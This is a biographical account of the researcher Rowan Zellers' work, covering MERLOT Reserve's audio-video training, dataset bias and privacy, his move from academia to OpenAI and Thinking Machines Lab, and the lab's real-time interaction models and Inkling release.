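MERLOT learned from the words spoken in videos, but not from how people said them or from any other sound. In *MERLOT Reserve*, Zellers, Lu and colleagues (2022) added the soundtrack and expanded the collection to 20 million videos and a billion frames. They took the idea of using sound from developmental psychologists, who think children learn partly by connecting their senses, so that hearing an event helps them understand what they see.

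The new model receives a video in five-second segments, each with one frame and three short snippets given as either words or sound. During training, a quarter of the snippets are hidden, and the model has to identify what belongs in each gap.

In one video, someone is cooking popcorn, and the hidden snippet is the sound of the pops slowing down. The model's joint encoder combines the frames and subtitles into a vector that predicts what belongs in the gap. An audio encoder separately turns the real snippet and the other hidden snippets in the batch into vectors. The model then has to match its prediction to the right snippet among about 48,000, including sounds from other stages of the same popping. By the end of training, the smaller version of the model gave the right snippet a probability of 60%. The subtitles could not have supplied this answer, so the model had to relate the sound to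 how far the cooking had progressed.

For hidden words, training minimizes

−(1/N) Σₜ log [ exp(σ ŵₜ·wₜ) / Σⱼ exp(σ ŵₜ·wⱼ) ],

where N is the number of snippets in the batch, ŵₜ is the prediction for gap t, wₜ is the vector of the snippet that belongs there, and σ controls how sharply the model separates close candidates. The fraction is the probability that the model gives to the right snippet. The team added the same quantity with gaps and snippets swapped, used the same method for hidden sounds, and kept frame matching from MERLOT. They dropped reordering.

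When the model received part of a soundtrack while predicting another part, it did well in training but learned little of use. The team suspected that it was matching details such as the type of microphone, so they trained it on two versions of every video. In one, the model received only frames and subtitles, and predicted missing words and sound. In the other, it also received sound, but predicted only missing words.

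The larger version, with 644 million parameters, got both the answer and the rationale right on 72.0% of VCR questions, the best result at the time. On TVQA, a set of questions about clips from American television shows, it scored 86.1%, compared with 78.4% for MERLOT and 89.4% for people. It also recognized 91.1% of activities in a set of short clips with sound, and 89.4% without it.

VCR's film stills are silent, so sound could help only by improving what the model learned beforehand, and it helped a little. In a controlled comparison after one pass through the training data, the smaller version chose the right answer 69.7% of the time when trained without sound, 70.4% when trained to predict sounds, and 70.7% when it also received sounds as input. Predicting whole snippets instead of separate words made a bigger difference, 2.5 points.

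Most of the seven-point lead over MERLOT must therefore have come from something other than sound, and the most likely explanation is the model's size. The smaller version, which is close to MERLOT in size, got both parts right on 62.6% of questions, less than MERLOT, despite training with sound and on more than three times as many videos. MERLOT had the advantage of larger images on VCR, however.

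The model was also limited to learning from clips of up to 40 seconds, and it depended on automatic subtitles. It could choose the right words or sound from a set of candidates but could not generate either.

### Bias and privacy in the YouTube data

About 30% of the videos selected for MERLOT were local television news, which in the United States covers crime heavily, sometimes in a racist and sensationalized way. Zellers and colleagues thought a model would probably learn the same patterns, but kept the news because the model did better with it than with how-to videos alone. They also noted that most popular YouTubers are men, that YouTube's recommendations affect what people make, and that its automatic captions probably handle pronouns poorly. They advised against using MERLOT in products.

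To protect privacy, the team favored popular channels over personal ones and published lists of video IDs instead of the videos. If somebody deletes a video from YouTube, others can no longer download it for the dataset, but the deletion does not remove what a model has already learned from it.

The team also tested whether MERLOT Reserve could identify people, using 120 celebrities. It picked the right name less than 11% of the time, whether it had a face, a voice or both. CLIP was right 86% of the time from faces. The team took MERLOT Reserve's low score as a sign that it would be even worse at recognizing ordinary people. The result is reassuring about the model as released, but the team tested it without further training, and anyone building a surveillance system would probably train it to recognize faces. The team acknowledged that such models could also help find activities of interest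 in surveillance footage without identifying anyone.

As with Grover, they released both models so that other researchers could study the risks.

### Awards and the end of the PhD

Zellers was a co-author, but not the lead, on three papers that won conference awards. MAUVE, led by Krishna Pillutla, won one of the six Outstanding Paper Awards that NeurIPS (2021) announced. It measures the gap between machine and human writing by accounting for both unnatural text a model is likely to produce and natural text it is unlikely to produce.

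NeuroLogic A*esque Decoding, led by Ximing Lu, helps a language model write text that meets set requirements, such as including certain words, by estimating where each choice will lead. NAACL's *Best papers* page (2022) lists the paper as "Best new method paper", while Zellers's publications page lists it as an Outstanding Paper.

The third paper, led by Jack Hessel, tests whether models can understand and explain the jokes in New Yorker cartoons. Zellers lists it as an ACL 2023 Best Paper, an award that came after he had left the university. According to the biography for his Chicago talk, he held graduate fellowships from the National Science Foundation and ARCS during his PhD.

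The dissertation covers SWAG, HellaSwag, VCR, TuringAdvice, PIGLeT and the two MERLOT models, but has no chapter on Grover. Zellers calls the models "just a step towards grounding", but argues that future AI systems should use the principles behind them. He completed the PhD in 2022. Choi and Farhadi chaired the reading committee, and Etzioni was its third member. In the acknowledgments, Zellers also thanks Zaid Harchaoui, who co-wrote MAUVE, as a member of his committee.

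## OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab, from 2022

Zellers applied for professorships in the fall of 2021, while he was finishing MERLOT Reserve. A mentor who managed research at an industrial lab had told him he would not be able to do the research he wanted there. He also enjoyed mentoring, and many of his most ambitious friends were applying too.

Zellers recalls in the first of two blog posts about his job search that his job talk had three parts, each meant to win over a different group. VCR was for people who suspected that commonsense reasoning was made up, PIGLeT was for those who liked older approaches to AI, and MERLOT supplied the record scores. He later thought he should have dropped PIGLeT, which excited him less than the rest. His first interview, at Chicago in February 2022, took place during a blizzard and did not lead to an offer. By the end of the search, he had done about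 160 one-on-one interviews with professors and was burnt out.

He interviewed with companies over the same months, at first mainly for one-year postdoctoral positions. In late spring he turned down all his academic offers and signed with OpenAI. He could have accepted a professorship and spent the first year in industry, a common arrangement in his field. He decided against it because he might never take up the post, and the university would then have lost a hiring slot.

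### Why he chose industry

In the second post, *Why I chose OpenAI over academia*, Zellers says he made the choice mainly because he thought OpenAI was the best place to pursue his research and because he wanted to live in San Francisco.

Zellers's biggest worry about universities was the cost of the research he wanted to do. He estimated that building one system and showing that it improves with scale could take years of graduate students' time and more than $100,000 in computing costs. He believed these costs were rising exponentially. As models became more expensive, he saw academics start to build on existing models instead of making their own.

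He also thought academic incentives were badly suited to such work. Professors need papers to win grants and to get their students internships, but a team that spends years on one large system cannot write many. Students who hope to become professors have to develop their own research agendas, while a large system needs many people to work on the same thing.

Zellers wondered whether any academics would still be doing his kind of research in about seven years, when a new professor comes up for tenure. If not, he would have to change direction, and he says that not wanting to do so was probably the main reason he chose industry.

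Zellers also wanted to concentrate on one problem at a time. Professors teach, apply for grants, run computing equipment and serve their departments, and a friend described the job to him as "a million little ants eating at one's time". Tenure did not make up for this. It makes professors hard to fire, but the academic job market makes it hard for them to move, whereas AI researchers in industry can change jobs easily.

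Zellers argues that professors are free in theory to study anything, but that this freedom is limited in practice if they lack resources, the right incentives or a supportive environment. He accepted that a company would support his research only if it fitted the company's products, and he was comfortable with that at OpenAI.

Zellers calls this an "n=1" perspective and says he is not qualified to give general advice because he has never been a professor. He was also writing as a happy employee of a company that was hiring. His point about cost is hard to dispute for anyone who wants to build large models. His point about freedom is weaker, because a company can change its products and a researcher has little say in that. Zellers could answer that researchers can leave, and he did move to another company within about three years.

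More than a year before Zellers, an AI safety researcher who posts as capybaralet had weighed the same choice and chosen academia, taking a tenure-track job at Cambridge. In *AI x-risk reduction*, capybaralet estimated that a professor can produce about ten new researchers in five years, against about three for someone in industry, and argued that professors can speak more freely, including in favor of regulation that would threaten technology companies' business. One commenter objected that nearly all the influential language research of the previous three years had come from industry, so a professor's main contribution might be to train people who then leave for companies. Capybaralet suggested working with industry, lobbying for government money and studying small-scale problems.

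Zellers and capybaralet disagree less than their choices suggest. Capybaralet did not much like coding and expected to have more influence through other people's work. In the same post, capybaralet accepts that someone with a clear research agenda and good reason to think they can advance it may do better to focus on their own research. Zellers had such an agenda and wanted to keep running experiments. But capybaralet was choosing a career to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe, a goal Zellers does not mention among his reasons.

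### GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. The model accepts images and text and produces text. Zellers says he worked on its "text+image understanding + evaluation".

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) credits Zellers under capability evaluations, vision evaluations, and the content of the paper and blog post. OpenAI's separate credits for the image features, *GPT‑4V(ision) technical work and authors* (2023), list him under evaluation data. They do not list him among the people who designed or trained the vision system, which suggests that his work on image understanding was mostly testing.

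One of OpenAI's examples resembles a question from VCR. When asked what is funny about a three-panel picture, GPT-4 explains that somebody has plugged a large, outdated monitor connector into a smartphone. OpenAI also tested GPT-4 on a range of exams written for people, with and without the ability to see images. Its score was the same on most exams. With images, its score rose from 157 to 163 out of 170 on the quantitative part of the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school, but fell from 36 to 30 out of 150 on the AMC 10, a school mathematics contest.

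OpenAI published much less about GPT-4 than Zellers and his colleagues had about Grover. It gave no details of the model's size, hardware, training data or training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". It also kept the weights private, whereas the Grover team had eventually released theirs. OpenAI planned to share more with outside parties who could advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

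The two policies differ greatly, but Zellers's argument for releasing Grover does not show what he would have wanted for GPT-4, because he thought in 2019 that larger models would be more dangerous. He does not discuss OpenAI's decision in his posts about the job search or on his publications page.

### GPT-4o

Zellers had a larger role in GPT-4o, which OpenAI announced on May 13, 2024. *Hello GPT-4o* (2024) introduced it as a model that can reason across audio, vision and text in real time. It can also speak its answers, which MERLOT Reserve could not do.

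Zellers writes that he "led video perception all the way through", including the architecture, pretraining, data and evaluations, and then helped make a real-time audio and video demo. The credits in OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) largely support this. OpenAI names him as one of four leads for visual perception, with Jamie Kiros, Raul Puri and Jiahui Yu. He was also one of four leads for data infrastructure and one of four for the real-time audio and video platform. He contributed to the demo and the announcement as well. The credits don't establish whether he led the video work alone, because they don't separate video from still images.

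### Joining Thinking Machines Lab

Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, publicly introduced Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025. According to Goldman (*Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati finally unveils her Thinking Machines Lab startup*, 2025), it had 29 employees, at least seven of them from OpenAI. In its announcement, the lab said that knowledge of how to train advanced AI was concentrated in a few top labs, which limited public discussion and people's ability to use AI well.

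The exact date Zellers joined the lab is unclear. Goldman names several of the 29 employees but not him, and he was posting as a member of the lab by July 2025. His website still listed the lab as his employer in July 2026. Kahn and Goldman reported in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (2026) that Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz went back to OpenAI in January 2026. All three were members of the founding team and had also been leads on GPT-4o.

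### Interaction models

In May 2026, Thinking Machines published *Interaction Models*, a research announcement about real-time multimodal AI, Zellers's field at the lab. The lab published it under its collective name, and Zellers's part in the work is not public.

Most voice assistants take turns with the user. The model waits until the user has finished, and takes in nothing new while it replies. Developers usually add a separate speech-detection program, much less intelligent than the model, to decide when a turn has ended. Such a system cannot start speaking in response to something it sees, so if someone asks it to count their push-ups, it may agree and then stay silent.

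An interaction model removes these turns. It takes in 200 milliseconds of sound, video and text, generates 200 milliseconds of output, and repeats. The output can be silence. Because input and output form one continuous sequence, the model can keep track of pauses, interruptions and the passing of time. A user can ask it to interrupt whenever they say something wrong, or to translate as they speak.

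Exchanges this short leave no time for long reasoning. When a task needs it, the interaction model sends the whole conversation to a second model, which works in the background. The interaction model keeps talking and listening, and brings in the results when they fit the conversation.

The interaction model also processes images and audio more directly than MERLOT Reserve did, without large separate encoders. It represents audio as the strength of the sound at different frequencies and divides images into small square patches. Both pass through small networks trained together with the main model from the start.

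The lab tested a version called TML-Interaction-Small, which has 276 billion parameters but uses only 12 billion of them at a time. The table compares it with three other real-time models. The OpenAI and Google models were set to do as little reasoning as possible. Higher numbers are better, except for delay.

| Test | TML-Interaction-Small | OpenAI GPT-realtime-2.0 | Google Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | Alibaba Qwen 3.5 Omni |
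|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay before taking a turn (seconds) | 0.40 | 1.18 | 0.57 | 2.14 |
| Handling interruptions and background speech | 77.8 | 46.8 | 54.3 | 39.0 |
| Spoken questions about video (%) | 54.0 | 57.5 | 54.7 | 59.0 |
| Following instructions in spoken conversation (%) | 43.4 | 37.6 | 26.8 | not reported |
| Refusing harmful typed requests (%) | 99.0 | 99.5 | 99.0 | 99.5 |

The new model was the quickest and by far the best at handling interruptions, but it did slightly worse than the other three on video questions. On a test of spoken reasoning, it scored 75.7% alone and 96.5% with help from the background model. With more time to reason, GPT-realtime-2.0 did better at following spoken instructions, scoring 48.5%, but took 1.63 seconds to respond.

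Thinking Machines also tested abilities for which it found existing benchmarks inadequate. In one test, a user might ask for a reminder to breathe in and out every four seconds. In another, the model has to speak at the same time as the user, for instance to supply a word whenever they slip into another language. Three more tests use video, with tasks such as counting repetitions of an exercise and saying when an action starts and stops. On the video tests, the other models stayed silent or gave wrong answers. The tests show abilities that turn-taking systems lack, but because the lab wrote or adapted the tests itself, they are weak evidence of how much better its model is in ordinary use.

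Models such as Moshi and PersonaPlex could already listen and speak at the same time, so Sean Goedecke, on his blog, calls the short exchanges "so far, so unoriginal". The lab also cites these models, but describes them as smaller and built more for speed than intelligence. Its main claim is to have combined speed and intelligence.

The lab's safety work aimed to make the model's spoken refusals sound natural without becoming less firm, and to keep the model refusing harmful requests during long conversations. For the first aim, the lab used synthetic speech to create training examples of both harmful requests and harmless ones that a model might wrongly refuse. For the second, the lab used an automated system to attack the model over many turns, and trained the model on suitable refusals.

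The only safety score in the lab's comparison comes from typed requests, so it does not measure refusals in long spoken conversations. The lab had itself said that real-time interaction tests safety differently, and it lists alignment and safety among the areas for further research. It also acknowledges that very long sessions remain difficult, that a poor internet connection makes the model much worse, and that its larger models are still too slow for real-time use.

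### Inkling

On July 15, 2026, the lab released Inkling, its first AI model for broad use. Inkling is open-weight, so developers can download and adapt it. Ghaffary (2026), in *Murati’s Thinking Machines releases first AI model for broad use*, reports that the lab did not intend to make money from the model. The lab earned revenue from Tinker, a tool for customizing models, and saw Inkling as part of its effort to build interaction models. It acknowledged that Inkling was "not the strongest model available today, closed or open".

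Inkling accepts text, images and sound. It has 975 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active at a time. Its training data included video and its design allows video input, but Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026) notes that Thinking Machines had not tested how well video input works. No public source describes a role for Zellers in building Inkling.

The lab made the weights public, a policy closer to Grover's than to GPT-4's. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) notes that Murati was at OpenAI when it withheld GPT-2, and suggests that she too may decide case by case whether to release weights.

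The lab also disclosed less about its training data than the Grover team had. In *Inkling*, Willison (2026) found that the model's documentation was much shorter than he expected from an American AI lab and contained almost nothing interesting about the data.

Inkling's size is another obstacle for outside researchers. It has 650 times as many parameters as Grover-Mega. According to Hugging Face, the full version needs two terabytes of graphics memory, which takes 16 Nvidia H200 chips. Compressed versions need less, and the smallest can run on limited hardware with some loss of accuracy. A university group can download the weights for free but may not be able to afford the hardware to study the full model. Zellers had worried about a similar problem in 2022.

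### Public statements on AI safety

Zellers appears to have made no public statement on AI safety, risk or regulation since joining OpenAI. In his post about choosing the company, he wrote that his thoughts on research and the field had evolved there, but that he might have to leave them for another post.

OpenAI's credits for GPT-4o do not list Zellers in the group that worked on safety, preparedness and policy. This reflects his job and is not evidence of his opinions on those subjects.

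*feb 2026 blog flow* (2026) is about Zellers rebuilding his website with two AI coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex. He found them very useful, but thought having to relay messages between them was "a bit clunky". He also said he wanted to post more often. He has accounts on Twitter and Bluesky, where a short remark about safety would be easy to miss.
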